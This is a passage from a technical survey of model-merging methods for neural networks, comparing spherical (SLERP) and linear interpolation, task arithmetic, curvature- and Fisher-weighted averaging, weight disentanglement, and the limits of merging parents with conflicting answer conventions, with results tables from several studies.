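Merging specialists from different domains is a harder test. Zhang and colleagues ran a clean comparison on text embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open language model, separately for four tasks: search, classification, clustering, and judging how similar two sentences are. They then merged the four specialists and scored the result on 41 English datasets.

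Each merge weighted the specialists either equally or in proportion to the amount of data each trained on. The linear method was task arithmetic, a weighted sum of the task vectors.

| Method | Weighting | Search | Clustering | Average over all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLERP, in a chain | by data | 57.18 | 46.47 | 65.71 |
| Task arithmetic (linear) | by data | 57.17 | 46.38 | 65.69 |
| Multi-SLERP | by data | 57.23 | 46.16 | 65.67 |
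| Multi-SLERP | equal | 46.73 | 52.53 | 63.24 |
| One model trained on all the data | none | 55.03 | 59.05 | 69.10 |

With the same weighting, the linear method and the two spherical ones score within 0.04 points of each other. Changing Multi-SLERP's weighting moves the average by 2.4 points, the search score by 10.5, and the clustering score by 6.4 in the opposite direction. The parents were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added low-rank weights, so they had probably not moved far from the base model.

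Every merge of the specialists scored at least 3.4 points below the single model trained on all the data. The same study also merged five models, each trained on a sample of 20% to 100% of the whole mixture. That merge scored 69.56, slightly above the single model, but required about three times as much training. Both experiments used Multi-SLERP, so the four-point gap between merging specialists and merging similar models comes from the parents and their training, not from the shape of the interpolation path.

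*A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (Sigrist and Waldis, 2025) reports a clearer ranking in favour of SLERP. Sigrist and Waldis used five methods from MergeKit to merge the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B with either its mathematics or programming version. Their tests covered hard mathematics, graduate-level science, long-text reasoning and general knowledge.

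The merged models mostly scored between their parents, but they did worse on the hard mathematics test. This result is less favourable than that of the Meditron merge. SLERP most often scored best among the merges, followed by linear merging and task arithmetic. TIES and DARE-TIES, which remove parts of the task vectors before combining them, did worst and often scored below both parents.

Sigrist and Waldis also trained simple classifiers on the output of each model's last layer to measure how much grammatical information it contained. Merged models often encoded more about word forms and sentence structure than either parent, especially in the mathematics merges. The classifiers' scores correlated only weakly with scores on the ordinary tests, at 0.14 to 0.33 even for the two most closely related kinds of information. A merged model can therefore encode more grammatical information without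 getting better at answering questions.

Sigrist and Waldis suggest that SLERP leads because it respects the geometry of the weights. Their experiment can't establish this, because they do not report the mixing weights. In MergeKit, SLERP takes a single t, while linear merging takes a separate weight for each parent, so it is easy to give the two methods different mixtures by accident. In the image experiment, the effect of t was large enough that even a modest mismatch could decide the ranking.

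*Darwin Family* (2026), which describes an evolutionary search for good merges, reports the opposite order for SLERP and DARE-TIES. The system used SLERP early in the search as a method that takes little compute, but SLERP consistently scored below DARE-TIES in the later evaluation, and the developers dropped it from the final selection. DARE-TIES has more settings than SLERP, so it may benefit more from an automated search than from a single hand-written configuration.

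### The strongest claims for SLERP

Some researchers claim much larger gains from SLERP than a fraction of a point. In a 2025 materials-science study, Wei Lu, Rachel Luu and Markus Buehler report that merged models can acquire abilities beyond those of their parents. They continued the pretraining of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on about a thousand scientific papers, fine-tuned the results on questions and answers, and trained them on preferences between pairs of responses. They then used SLERP to merge each one with the general instruction-following model.

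On questions about topics like spider silk and bio-inspired design, the best Mistral merges scored more than 20% higher, in relative terms, than the general Mistral model. For Llama the gain was about 12%. SmolLM, which has 1.7 billion weights, did best without merging, and the researchers concluded that merging may help only models that are large enough.

The gains over the general model are large, but they include what the model learned from the scientific papers and the later training. To isolate the effect of merging, the researchers compared each merge with the average score of its parents. A merge can beat this average and still be worse than the better parent. For example, if the parents score 0.60 and 0.80, a merge that scores 0.75 does both. Some merges scored higher than both parents, which is stronger evidence that merging itself helped.

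The headline comparisons don't show whether the spherical path helped, because they compare the merges with their parents and with unmerged models, not with a linear merge at a tuned t. The merges were also easy ones, since they combined a specialist with its own general-purpose relative. As with Meditron, part of the benefit may come from restoring general abilities that the specialised training had weakened. The claim about size is weaker still, because the only small model, at 1.7B, comes from a different family with different pretraining, so its result could reflect either size or family.

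Rage and colleagues proposed Layer-Adaptive SLERP, which interpolates along the arc with separate mixing weights for the attention, feed-forward and embedding parts of the network. They report more than 50 merges across six architectures with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, with significant improvements in stability and performance. They write in the abstract that linear interpolation causes "destructive interference between conflicting parameters", but the abstract includes no scores and does not specify how they tuned the linear baseline.

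This method combines SLERP with layer-specific weights, so if its baseline was LERP with a single t for the whole network, any improvement could come from the layer-specific weights alone. Isolating the effect of SLERP would require a comparison with LERP using equally well-tuned layer-specific weights. LERP tuned this way can come very close to SLERP, because the arc adds only a slight change of scale. SLERP also does not reduce interference. Where two task vectors push a weight in opposite directions, SLERP adds them as LERP does, and the opposing parts cancel.

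*Amadeus-Verbo Technical Report* justifies its choice of SLERP by the constant rate of change along the path. This matters in animation, SLERP's original use, but a merged model is a single point on the path, and the speed at that point does not affect its weights. *Evaluating Embedding Generalization* (2025) credits SLERP with avoiding a "catastrophic misalignment" that can occur with linear averaging. But when the parents' weights do not line up, as in the small swapped-unit network of the previous section, SLERP and LERP both fail.

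### The early leaderboard record

Much of SLERP's reputation comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard. According to tianpan.co's *Model Merging in Production* (2026), by early 2024 almost all the top places were held by merges, typically made from two or three fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B. Labonne's tutorial merge, Marcoro14-7B-slerp, was one of the entries that helped make SLERP popular.

The record shows that merges that took little compute could score well on the leaderboard's tests. It is poor evidence that SLERP was better than LERP, because nobody entered a matched linear version of every spherical merge. If 80 of 100 entries use SLERP, 20 use LERP, and the method makes no difference, the top entry still has an 80% chance of being a SLERP merge.

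Selection also inflates the winning scores. If 100 merges are equally good and random error shifts each score by about half a point, the best of them will appear about 1.25 points better than it is. That is more than any of the gaps between LERP and SLERP on the Meditron tests. The problem grows when developers choose high-ranking parents and then test the merge on the same questions, because the merge inherits some of the advantage a parent gained through luck or exposure to those questions. Labonne acknowledged this weakness in Marcoro14. To compare the methods properly, a developer would choose t on one set of questions and report the score on another.

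### When the choice has mattered

When merging the full weights of closely related models, the choice between spherical and linear interpolation has seldom mattered. In some cases it cannot matter, because the software falls back to linear interpolation (LERP). The merging code in *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025), which combines a model that reasons at length with one that answers quickly, also has this fallback.

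The main exception is Bolton and colleagues' study, in which linear and spherical merges differed noticeably on several tasks, possibly because some of the parent models were far apart. Such distance can make either method fail, and SLERP failed completely on one pair of mathematics and programming models.

The choice between SLERP and linear merging should matter more when interpolating between task vectors, where an equal SLERP merge can keep 71% of each parent's update instead of 50%. The image experiment gives a rough idea of the effect, although it involved only one update. In the linear merge, raising that update's strength from 50% to 75% improved the vision score by 6.2 points and lowered language fidelity by 8.2. Task-vector SLERP might therefore better preserve a skill that weakens when its update is halved, but with a greater risk of disturbing the other parent's skill.

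Because task-vector SLERP is a scaled linear sum, the useful comparison is between the scale it sets automatically and one tuned on held-out questions. None of the studies above reports this comparison. With held-out data available, tuning both t and λ can produce every merge that SLERP can produce from two task vectors, as well as others that it can't.

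## What decides how much of each parent's skill remains

A merged model keeps more of a parent's skill when more of that parent's task vector survives the merge, and when the other parent's task vector leaves the weights behind that skill alone. The quadratic approximation from the discussion of SLERP's geometry gives an estimate of both effects. Moving from parent A's weights θ_A to a nearby point θ adds roughly

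½ (θ − θ_A)ᵀ H_A (θ − θ_A)

to the loss on A's task. The curvature matrix H_A has one row and one column for every weight. Its diagonal entries give the cost of moving a single weight, and the other entries give the extra cost or saving from moving two weights together. The formula has no term for the slope of the loss because it assumes that training has brought A to a minimum, where the slope is zero. Lu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging on Loss Landscape*, build a theory of merging on this approximation.

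An equal average sits at θ_base + ½τ_A + ½τ_B, and parent A sits at θ_base + τ_A. The merge has therefore moved away from A by half the difference between the two task vectors. Squaring that half and multiplying by the ½ in the formula gives one eighth:

added loss on A's task ≈ ⅛ (τ_A − τ_B)ᵀ H_A (τ_A − τ_B)

B's task has its own formula with H_B in place of H_A, so the same merge can cost one parent much more than the other. Multiplying out the brackets separates three effects:

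- Dilution, ⅛ τ_Aᵀ H_A τ_A, is the cost of keeping only half of A's own update.
- Interference, ⅛ τ_Bᵀ H_A τ_B, is the cost of B's update moving weights that A is sensitive to.
- Overlap, −¼ τ_Aᵀ H_A τ_B, lowers the cost when the two updates agree in the directions that matter to A and raises it when they oppose each other.

All three grow with the size of the updates. Doubling the length of both task vectors without changing their directions would quadruple the estimated damage.

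An example with two weights shows why the size of a task vector alone doesn't determine how much skill remains. Suppose A's loss has a curvature of 100 in the first weight and 1 in the second, and that A's fine-tuning moved only the first weight, by 0.1. Dilution then adds ⅛ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.125 to A's loss. If B moved the second weight by 0.3, its task vector is three times as long as A's, but it adds only another 0.011. If B instead moved the first weight by −0.1, the total added loss is 0.5, which is all that A's fine-tuning had gained, because the two updates cancel and the merge is the base model.

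### Dilution on its own

In the simplest case, B's update changes nothing that A's loss depends on, so interference and overlap are zero. If the merge keeps a fraction s of A's update, the added loss on A's task is (1 − s)² times the base model's excess loss, which is the amount by which its loss on that task exceeds A's.

| Merge | Fraction s of each update | Base's excess loss that remains | Gain from fine-tuning that survives |
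|---|---|---|---|
| Average of two parents | 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| SLERP on two perpendicular task vectors of equal length | 0.707 | 9% | 91% |
| Full addition of the task vectors | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Average of three parents | 0.333 | 44% | 56% |
| Average of four parents | 0.25 | 56% | 44% |
| Average of eight parents | 0.125 | 77% | 23% |

Applying half of an update recovers three quarters of the gain because the loss falls fastest at the start of the path from the base to A. Averaging therefore loses fairly little of each parent's gain when there are two parents, but much more when there are many. The SLERP row applies only to interpolation between task vectors, not between whole weights.

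The merges of a vision model with its source, described in the previous section, offer a rough check, with only one update involved and so no interference from another. Keeping 75%, 50% and 25% of that update lowered the vision score by 0.4, 6.6 and 18.3 points. A quadratic curve fitted to the 18.3-point drop predicts drops of 2.0 points at 75% and 8.1 at 50%. The observed drops are smaller at both points but follow the same general shape.

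### How strongly to add the updates

Full addition looks best in the table only because the table leaves out interference. Let r be the interference term divided by the dilution term, and suppose that the overlap term is zero. If the merge adds both task vectors at strength s, the share of the base's excess loss that remains on A's task is

(1 − s)² + r s²

The next table shows how much of A's gain survives.

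| Strength s | No interference (r = 0) | Mild interference (r = 0.25) | Strong interference (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (plain average) | 75% | 69% | 50% |
| 0.707 (SLERP, perpendicular task vectors) | 91% | 79% | 41% |
| 1 (full addition) | 100% | 75% | 0% |

The best strength is 1/(1 + r). Averaging uses a strength of 0.5, which is best at r = 1, when B's update would hurt A's task as much as A's own update helps it. SLERP's 0.707 is best at r ≈ 0.41. SLERP's factors depend only on the angle between the task vectors, not on r, so a strength tuned on held-out questions can do better.

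### Where the estimate breaks down

A parent is rarely at an exact minimum, because developers often stop fine-tuning early and a minimum on the training data is not a minimum on new data. The approximation implies that no merge can beat A on A's task, yet the medical merge in the previous section beat both of its parents on all six tests. Moving away from a parent can evidently remove some of the errors it picked up in fine-tuning, which the formula does not account for.

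The approximation is also reliable only over short distances. Lu and colleagues bound the total damage by a quadratic part plus a remainder that grows with the cube of the distance between the merge and its parents. The curvature changes along a long path, so H_A may be a poor guide to the loss at the other end. This matters most for parents trained far from their base, a case that a later section covers.

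Lu and colleagues also assume that all the specialists lie in one connected region of low loss. Their evidence for this is mixed. Their supplement, *Model Merging on Loss Landscapes*, plots the loss of image classifiers on a plane through the fine-tuned models and describes high-loss barriers between the minima of different tasks. They call the plot consistent with their assumption, but the assumption was meant to rule out such barriers.

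Loss and accuracy can also diverge. A classifier's answer changes only when another option overtakes it, so a very confident model can lose a good deal of confidence without making new mistakes, while one whose top answers lead only narrowly may start failing at once. In Lu and colleagues' tests on the smallest CLIP model, averaging eight image specialists with equal weights gave 65.3% accuracy. The model scored about 48% before fine-tuning and the specialists averaged 90.9%, so the merge kept roughly 40% of the gain in accuracy, well above the 23% of the gain in loss that dilution alone would leave.

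### When adding one skill leaves the other alone

Interference disappears entirely if adding B's task vector does not change the network's outputs on A's inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, named this property weight disentanglement. For two task vectors added at strengths a and b, it requires

f(x, θ_base + aτ_A + bτ_B) = f(x, θ_base + aτ_A) for every x among A's inputs

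and the same with the roles of A and B exchanged. On inputs that belong to neither task, the merged model has to behave like the base.

Weight disentanglement is defined only for tasks with separate inputs, so it cannot hold for parents that answer the same question differently. A fully disentangled merge can still dilute a parent's skill. At a = 0.25, it does as well on A's task as the base plus a quarter of A's update, which may not be very good.

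Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how often adding one task vector changed a model's predictions on the other task's inputs, which ideally would stay the same. In CLIP, this error was small near the base model and grew once the scaling factors exceeded 1. This is another reason to be careful with task-vector SLERP at wide angles, where the factors can approach 2.

The property comes from pretraining. The same researchers trained networks from random weights on eight image tasks and added up the task vectors. The specialists averaged 48.5% accuracy on their own tasks, but the merged network scored 5.5%, compared with 5.3% for the untrained network. When they started from pretrained CLIP instead, the merged network scored 71.4%.

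Larger CLIP models were more disentangled than smaller ones, and the type of fine-tuning also mattered. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned a linear approximation of the network around the base, in which the effects of different updates on the output add up. This raised the accuracy of the eight-task merge from 71.4% to 76.5% for the smallest model and from 85.1% to 88.5% for the largest. Ordinary fine-tuning does not work in this linear way, since putting ordinary task vectors into the approximation lowered the smallest model's merge to 57.1%. *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024) reports that training only the attention weights is a simpler way to favour disentanglement. The resulting task vectors tolerated a wider range of strengths.

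More recent work connects disentanglement to the curvature formula. In the linear approximation, adding τ_B at strength b changes the output for input x by b times the product of τ_B with the output's gradient at x. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, square this change and average it over A's inputs, which gives

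b² τ_Bᵀ G_A τ_B

This has the same form as the interference term, with G_A in place of H_A. They show that G_A is the standard curvature matrix for a squared-error loss. In this approximation, a model is disentangled when B's update lies entirely in directions that are flat for A.

The formula also suggests a way to train parents that merge well. While fine-tuning B, Porrello and colleagues penalize moving its weights in directions where the other tasks' loss rises steeply. This requires none of the other tasks' data, only their curvature matrices, compressed into two small matrices per layer. The merged models were also less sensitive to the strength of the task vectors, so the strength did not need tuning on held-out data.

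Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, ask why a pretrained network would be disentangled. They treat each column of a weight matrix as a feature and prove that, in the linear approximation, two tasks cannot interfere if the network's outputs for them depend on separate sets of features. Such a network should also have perpendicular columns for different tasks. In a pretrained CLIP model, the angles between columns do cluster tightly around 90°.

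These angles alone don't show that the network has given each task its own features, because columns of several hundred random numbers would also be within a few degrees of perpendicular. Liu and colleagues accept that real tasks often share features, which breaks the guarantee. To address this, they add a penalty during fine-tuning that keeps the columns of each update perpendicular to one another, and it improved the results of several merging methods.

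Perpendicular task vectors seem to be common even without such a penalty. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained two versions of the language model Qwen3-8B to complete tasks in simulated apps, one on easy tasks and one on harder ones. The cosine between their task vectors was only 0.06 to 0.10, although the sets of weights they changed noticeably overlapped by about 65%. Merging them did about as well as training one model on both sets of tasks. But the test had only 168 tasks, and the trained models completed just 12% to 16% of them, so it could not have detected a modest difference.

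Interference can be large even when the cosine between the task vectors is near zero. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but if A's curvature is 10 in the first weight and 1 in the second, the interference and dilution terms are equal and the overlap term is not zero. McClendon cites work in which task vectors with a small overall cosine still shared many of their most important directions.

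### Weighting each parent by curvature

If the quadratic estimate is right, the best merge is the point where the estimated losses of A and B add up to the least. Setting the slope of that sum to zero gives

τ_merged = (H_A + H_B)⁻¹ (H_A τ_A + H_B τ_B)

When the two curvature matrices are equal, the formula reduces to a plain average. Where only parent A is sensitive to a weight, the merge keeps A's full update to that weight instead of diluting it. The formula doesn't use the length of the weights or the angle between the parents, so it gives no reason to use spherical interpolation.

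Curvature-weighted merging can still be read as a kind of average on a curved space. Like the Karcher mean, it minimises a sum of squared distances to the parents, but it measures distance by how much changing the weights raises the loss. *Generalizing the Geometry of Model Merging Through Frechet Averages* (2026) develops this view and applies it to LoRA adapters, which store each update as a product of two small matrices. Many different pairs of matrices have the same product, so averaging the small matrices directly can combine numbers that do not correspond to each other.

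Nobody can compute the full matrices for a large model. With seven billion weights, each would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging* (2021) replaces them with the diagonal of the Fisher information, an average of squared gradients that approximates the curvature near a minimum. Each weight of the merged model is then a separate weighted average:

θ_merged = (F_A θ_A + F_B θ_B) / (F_A + F_B)

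Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.53 in A and 0.49 in B, with a curvature of 9 for A and 1 for B. The plain average is 0.51, and the average weighted by curvature is 0.526. Weighting by curvature lowers the estimated loss, summed over both tasks, from 0.0020 to 0.0007, but raises B's share of it from 0.0002 to 0.0006.

Fisher weighting beat plain averaging in the 2021 experiments, but it did worse when Lu and colleagues merged eight CLIP specialists. The table gives the smallest model's accuracy on each task, in percent.

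| Task | Specialist | Plain average | Fisher-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 75.5 | 65.0 | 70.7 |
| Textures | 79.1 | 50.6 | 59.8 |
| Car models | 80.6 | 57.5 | 75.1 |
| Aerial photographs | 96.1 | 71.5 | 62.0 |
| House numbers | 97.5 | 64.7 | 35.1 |
| Traffic signs | 99.0 | 52.9 | 33.8 |
| Handwritten digits | 99.7 | 87.1 | 54.2 |
| Satellite land use | 99.9 | 72.9 | 40.9 |
| Average | 90.9 | 65.3 | 53.9 |

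Fisher weighting helped on the three tasks with the least accurate specialists and hurt on the other five. Accuracy on traffic signs and house numbers fell almost to its level before fine-tuning, 32.6% and 31.6% respectively. This is probably because a specialist that classifies nearly every training image correctly has gradients close to zero, so its Fisher values are tiny and it contributes almost nothing to the average. The curvature at its minimum is small, but the merged weights are well away from that minimum, at a point where the loss is much higher.

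Lu and colleagues blame the diagonal, which is too coarse a summary of the curvature because it treats every weight as independent of the others. *Dynamic Fisher-weighted Model Merging via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) also lists this as a weakness of its own method. The quality of the estimate matters too. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) replaced the Fisher values with a running average of squared gradients that the training software already keeps. On eight versions of the language model T5, this worked considerably better than standard Fisher merging, though its performance could drop when the parents were not fully trained. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative, RegMean, which picks the merged weights whose outputs come closest to those of the parents, so it partly accounts for how weights act together.

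Lu and colleagues' own method estimates curvature only along a few directions per layer, those in which each task vector is largest. It reached 83.3% on the smallest CLIP model and 90.65% on the largest, compared with 82.2% and 90.59% for a method that uses the same directions but ignores curvature. Curvature therefore added about one point at most, far less than the choice of directions and update strength.

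The exact minimum of their quadratic objective is an average of the task vectors, but they found that averaging diluted each vector far too much. They replaced the average with a sum and varied its scale. On the smallest model, accuracy was 60.1% at a scale of 0.2, 76.4% at 0.5 and 83.3% at 1. The quadratic estimate had apparently overstated how much the tasks would interfere at full strength.

Other methods use curvature more sparingly. *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives each layer one mixing coefficient and merges high-curvature layers more cautiously. *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching* (2023) traces merging error to differences between the parents' gradients and uses estimated curvature to reduce those differences. This correction was crucial for adding four sentiment-analysis tasks to one language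 model at full strength, without tuning the scale.

### Averaging against routing

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) reports the most direct test of dilution in language models. It compares weight averaging to blending inheritance, the old theory that offspring are an average of their parents. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin argued against Darwin that blending would halve a rare useful trait at every cross until it disappeared. Similarly, when only one of N parents has learned a skill, averaging cuts the weight update for that skill to 1/N of its size.

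Gilestro trained three LoRA specialists on Qwen2.5 models, one each for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. A program marked every answer right or wrong. The experiments compared the specialists with their merges and with routing, which sent each question to the matching specialist.

On easy tasks, merged models outscored every parent. With the 7-billion-weight model, the merge scored 0.87 against 0.81 for the best specialist, and led in all three training runs. With the 0.5-billion-weight model, the scores were 0.65 and 0.59 over five runs, although the plain average's lead was not statistically clear. The comparison favours the merge because the test covers all three kinds of puzzle and each specialist trained on only one. More usefully, only the merged models were competent at all three.

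Averaging did worse than routing on the hard tasks. At 7 billion weights, the averaged model scored 0.41, the same as the best specialist, while routing scored 0.50 and was ahead in every run. Averaging did improve the score on the weakest kind of puzzle, so it spread the skills more evenly without raising the total. The gap on hard tasks was wider in a separate model family, SmolLM2, where routing scored 0.33 and averaging scored 0.17, below the best specialist.

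The difference came from how much each base model depended on its specialists' training, not from model size or task difficulty. The 7-billion-weight base could already do most of the easy puzzles, so diluting that training did little harm. Averaging scored 1.00 on two of the three kinds of puzzle, and routing had no advantage. The weaker 0.5-billion-weight base depended more on the training, and routing beat averaging even on the easy puzzles.

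Gilestro calls the deciding quantity headroom, the gap between the averaged model's score and the score the parents would get together if every question went to the right one. Headroom helps decide whether averaging is good enough, but it has limits as an explanation. The router in these experiments knew which specialist each question belonged to, so its lead over averaging equaled the headroom by definition. A router that had to guess would sometimes choose the wrong specialist and gain less. Measuring headroom also requires building the merged model and testing it against the specialists, so it can't predict the result of a merge in advance.

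## Parents that answer the same question in different ways

The specialists in the previous section were trained for separate tasks, so one merged model could in principle have done all of them. A merged model can't match both parents when they have learned contradictory answers to the same prompt. For example, parent A may have learned to sort lists in ascending order and parent B in descending order. If a user asks the merged model to sort a list without specifying the order, the list it returns will be wrong by at least one parent's convention.

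Gilestro states this as a formal proposition that holds whatever training the model has had. The limit is easy to calculate. Let p(a | x) be the probability that the merged model gives A's answer to prompt x, and p(b | x) the probability that it gives B's. If the two answers differ, then

p(a | x) + p(b | x) ≤ 1

When the conventions of parents A and B require different answers to the same prompt, the merged model's answer can match at most one of them. Its accuracy on such prompts, averaged over the two conventions, is therefore at most 50%. If these prompts make up a share c of a test and the model gets everything else right, its average accuracy on the whole test is at most 1 − c/2, or 90% when 20% of the prompts are in conflict.

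This argument doesn't depend on the weights, so it applies to LERP, SLERP and curvature-weighted merging, and also to a single model trained on both parents' data. Even routing doesn't help unless the router has information besides the prompt, such as which parent's convention the user expects.

Under this limit, a merge can still copy parent A, scoring 100% by A's convention and 0% by B's. Interpolation can do worse, because it can weaken both parents' answers at once.

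### How opposite updates cancel

Take a network with one weight w that multiplies a positive input. A positive output means "sort upwards" and a negative one means "sort downwards". The base has w = 0 and no preference. Fine-tuning moves A to +1 and B to −1, so the linear merge is

w(t) = (1 − t)(+1) + t(−1) = 1 − 2t

At t = 0.5 the merged weight is 0, as in the base model. At t = 0.4 it is 0.2, so the network sorts upwards every time, as A does, but with a weaker preference. At t = 0.6 it sorts downwards every time. No value of t preserves both behaviours. SLERP doesn't help, because it falls back to LERP for opposite weights. Adding both task vectors at full strength also gives 0.

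Now suppose the network has two weights and two inputs, and A's questions use only input 1 while B's use only input 2. The parents are A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), so their average is (0.5, 0.5). On either kind of question, the merged network outputs 0.5 instead of 1. The sign is still right, so it keeps both skills.

You can't tell from the angle between the task vectors which of these cases applies. Suppose a shared question sets both inputs to 1, and the task vectors are A = (1, 0) and B = (0, −1). They are perpendicular, yet A's output is +1 and B's is −1. Their average, (0.5, −0.5), gives 0.

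### Telling the model which convention applies

The argument assumes that the two conventions apply to exactly the same prompt. If a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) specifies the sorting direction, the model receives a different prompt for each convention. In the toy network, such an instruction could switch on input 1 for one convention and input 2 for the other, so the two would no longer conflict.

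Training can tie a habit to such a cue. *Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding* (2026) describes a model that answers better when the prompt contains a control marker for its reasoning mode. The marker also affected answer length more than whether the model was trained with reasoning.

Merging can't by itself link a cue to a convention. If neither parent learned to respond to a cue, adding one to the merged model's prompt shouldn't help it pick the right convention. A developer who expects to merge two models with different conventions would have to train each parent with its own cue. Even then, interpolation may weaken the link.

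Prompt format also changes how much conflict a test detects. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, merged LoRA specialists built on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B and measured how far each merge's next-word probabilities departed from what the separate updates would produce if their effects simply added up. With two specialists, wrapping the prompts in a standard instruction template made this departure about twenty times smaller. With six, the same template made it larger. Inside the network, interference was 1.7 to 1.8 times larger with the template than without it. A merge that looks sound in one prompt format may therefore behave differently in another.

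### Relabelled images and opposite sorting rules

Gilestro first tested the effect of contradictory answers in small image classifiers. Independently trained networks average badly because their hidden units are numbered differently. To separate this mismatch from real conflict, Gilestro realigned the hidden units of each pair of networks, rescaled them to match, and measured the barrier before and after.

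Two networks trained on the same task from different random weights had a barrier of 0.04, which realignment cut to 0.001. Two networks trained on the same images, but with conflicting labels for some classes, had a barrier of 0.502, which realignment cut only to 0.497. The realignment method may have missed a better match, since Gilestro checked only that it could recover a shuffled and rescaled copy of a network. But it had removed nearly all of the barrier between the two networks without conflicting labels.

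As Gilestro raised the share of conflicting classes, the merged classifier's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03. Conflicting labels alone wouldn't force accuracy nearly this low, because a model that copied one parent would score close to 1 by that parent's labels. An accuracy of 0.03 is also below the 0.10 expected from guessing among ten classes, so the merged network was probably giving consistent answers that the test counted as wrong. The two relabellings may have cancelled, as in the one-weight example, leaving labels close to the base model's original ones.

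In the language-model version, Gilestro trained pairs of LoRA specialists on ambiguous requests to sort a list, with the two parents in each pair learning opposite sort directions. Each parent still did well under its own convention. At full conflict, the merged models scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 in three training runs, compared with 0.23 to 0.25 for the parents.

The merged models were worse in all three runs, but the parents' scores were low and the loss varied a lot. If the test averages over both conventions, a merge that followed one parent would score about 0.12. Two of the runs are close to that, so only the run that scored 0.02 clearly shows damage beyond the unavoidable loss.

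By contrast, parents without conflicting skills merged well. Gilestro trained pairs of image classifiers from a shared base, each on the classes that the other lacked. Each classifier forgot the other's classes and scored about 0.50 over the full set, while a model with their averaged weights scored 0.955. Extra training did not change this result, as the next section discusses. Language models with disjoint skills also merged without harm when trained on the same budget as the conflicting pairs.

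The recovery from 0.50 to 0.955 is impressive, but it is easier than combining two new skills. The shared base could already classify images before the copies split, and averaging halves each copy's later changes. The merge may therefore have recovered much of the base's original ability.

Gilestro merged models in these experiments by averaging their weights or adapters and did not test SLERP. Beyond the unavoidable loss, SLERP might do more or less damage than averaging.

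### Six generations of forced merging

Developers often merge models that are themselves merges, so Gilestro also tested repeated merging. Three lineages of LoRA adapters started from the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model. In each of six generations, Gilestro trained every lineage on 300 examples of one new skill and 150 examples of its earlier skills. The six skills came from public datasets and included science questions, reading comprehension and pronoun resolution. The lineages learned them in different orders.

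In some experiments, a lineage could then average its adapter with another one. Gilestro chose the mixing weight from 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 using held-out questions. The table gives the final accuracy across all six skills, averaged over three training runs.

| Merging rule | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged adapter | 0.79 |
| Merge for the first few generations, then stop | 0.79 |
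| Merge with the lineage's own adapter from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Merge with another lineage in every generation | 0.27 |

Lineages forced to merge with each other did about as well as unmerged ones for three generations, then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Selective merging learned faster at the start (0.68 against 0.60), but by the end no merging rule did better than never merging. Merging with an ancestor worked much better than merging with another lineage, but still scored about 14 points lower than not merging.

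Conflicting answer formats seemed a natural explanation for the collapse, which began around the time that new partners introduced these conflicts instead of new skills. Two of the datasets ask for a choice between two options, but one expects "yes" or "no" and the other expects "1" or "2".

Gilestro tested this by changing when the lineages learned the conflicting pair of skills. Every lineage learned the pair in generations 1 and 2 in one schedule, and in generations 5 and 6 in another. Forced merging collapsed in both, to final scores of 0.28 and 0.39. When the pair came early, accuracy dipped, recovered by generation 3 and collapsed from generation 5. When it came late, the collapse began in generation 4, before either conflicting skill had been taught.

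The conflict therefore can't explain when the collapse happened. Gilestro concludes that conflicting conventions determine how much error each merge adds, while a factor that grows over the generations determines when further training stops repairing that error. This factor could be the age of the adapters or the number of skills they hold. Both rose together in every schedule, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

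The experiment is also weak evidence for the first half of that conclusion. The unmerged lineages learned all six skills and reached 0.80, so one adapter can evidently handle both answer formats. A yes-or-no question looks different from a pronoun puzzle, and the model can use that difference to choose the format. This makes the problem easier than the ambiguous sorting request, and a merged adapter could in principle have solved it.

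### Thinking first or answering at once

Real models can also differ in how they format an answer. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought between an opening and a closing marker before giving its answer, while an ordinary instruction-following model answers directly. A single response can't follow both formats, even when both models would reach the same answer.

*RAIN-Merging* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct so that it would follow instructions about format and length more closely. The main directions of the two task vectors were nearly perpendicular, with similarities below 0.1 throughout the network. Even so, when the instruction model's task vector was added, 6.4% of outputs lacked the marker that ends the reasoning. Without that marker, software can't separate the reasoning from the answer, and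 a short answer may appear to break a length limit.

Their remedy, RAIN-Merging, keeps the reasoning model's layout and removes the parts of the instruction update that would disturb it. If h is the input to a layer at one of the markers, an update Δ changes the layer's output there by Δh. Replacing Δ with

Δ − (Δh)hᵀ / (hᵀh)

makes that change exactly zero. For example, if h = (1, 0), an update row of (0.3, 0.2) becomes (0, 0.2). Huang and colleagues do this for many inputs at once, taken from 150 reasoning examples. They then use a few hundred instruction examples to strengthen the update in the parts of the network that attend to instructions.

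The table gives the average scores on four tests of instruction following and on a group of reasoning and general tests.

| Model | Instruction following | Reasoning and general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following parent | 52.92 | 43.32 |
| Reasoning parent | 44.12 | 51.03 |
| Task arithmetic | 45.96 | 49.59 |
| SLERP | 45.95 | 50.97 |
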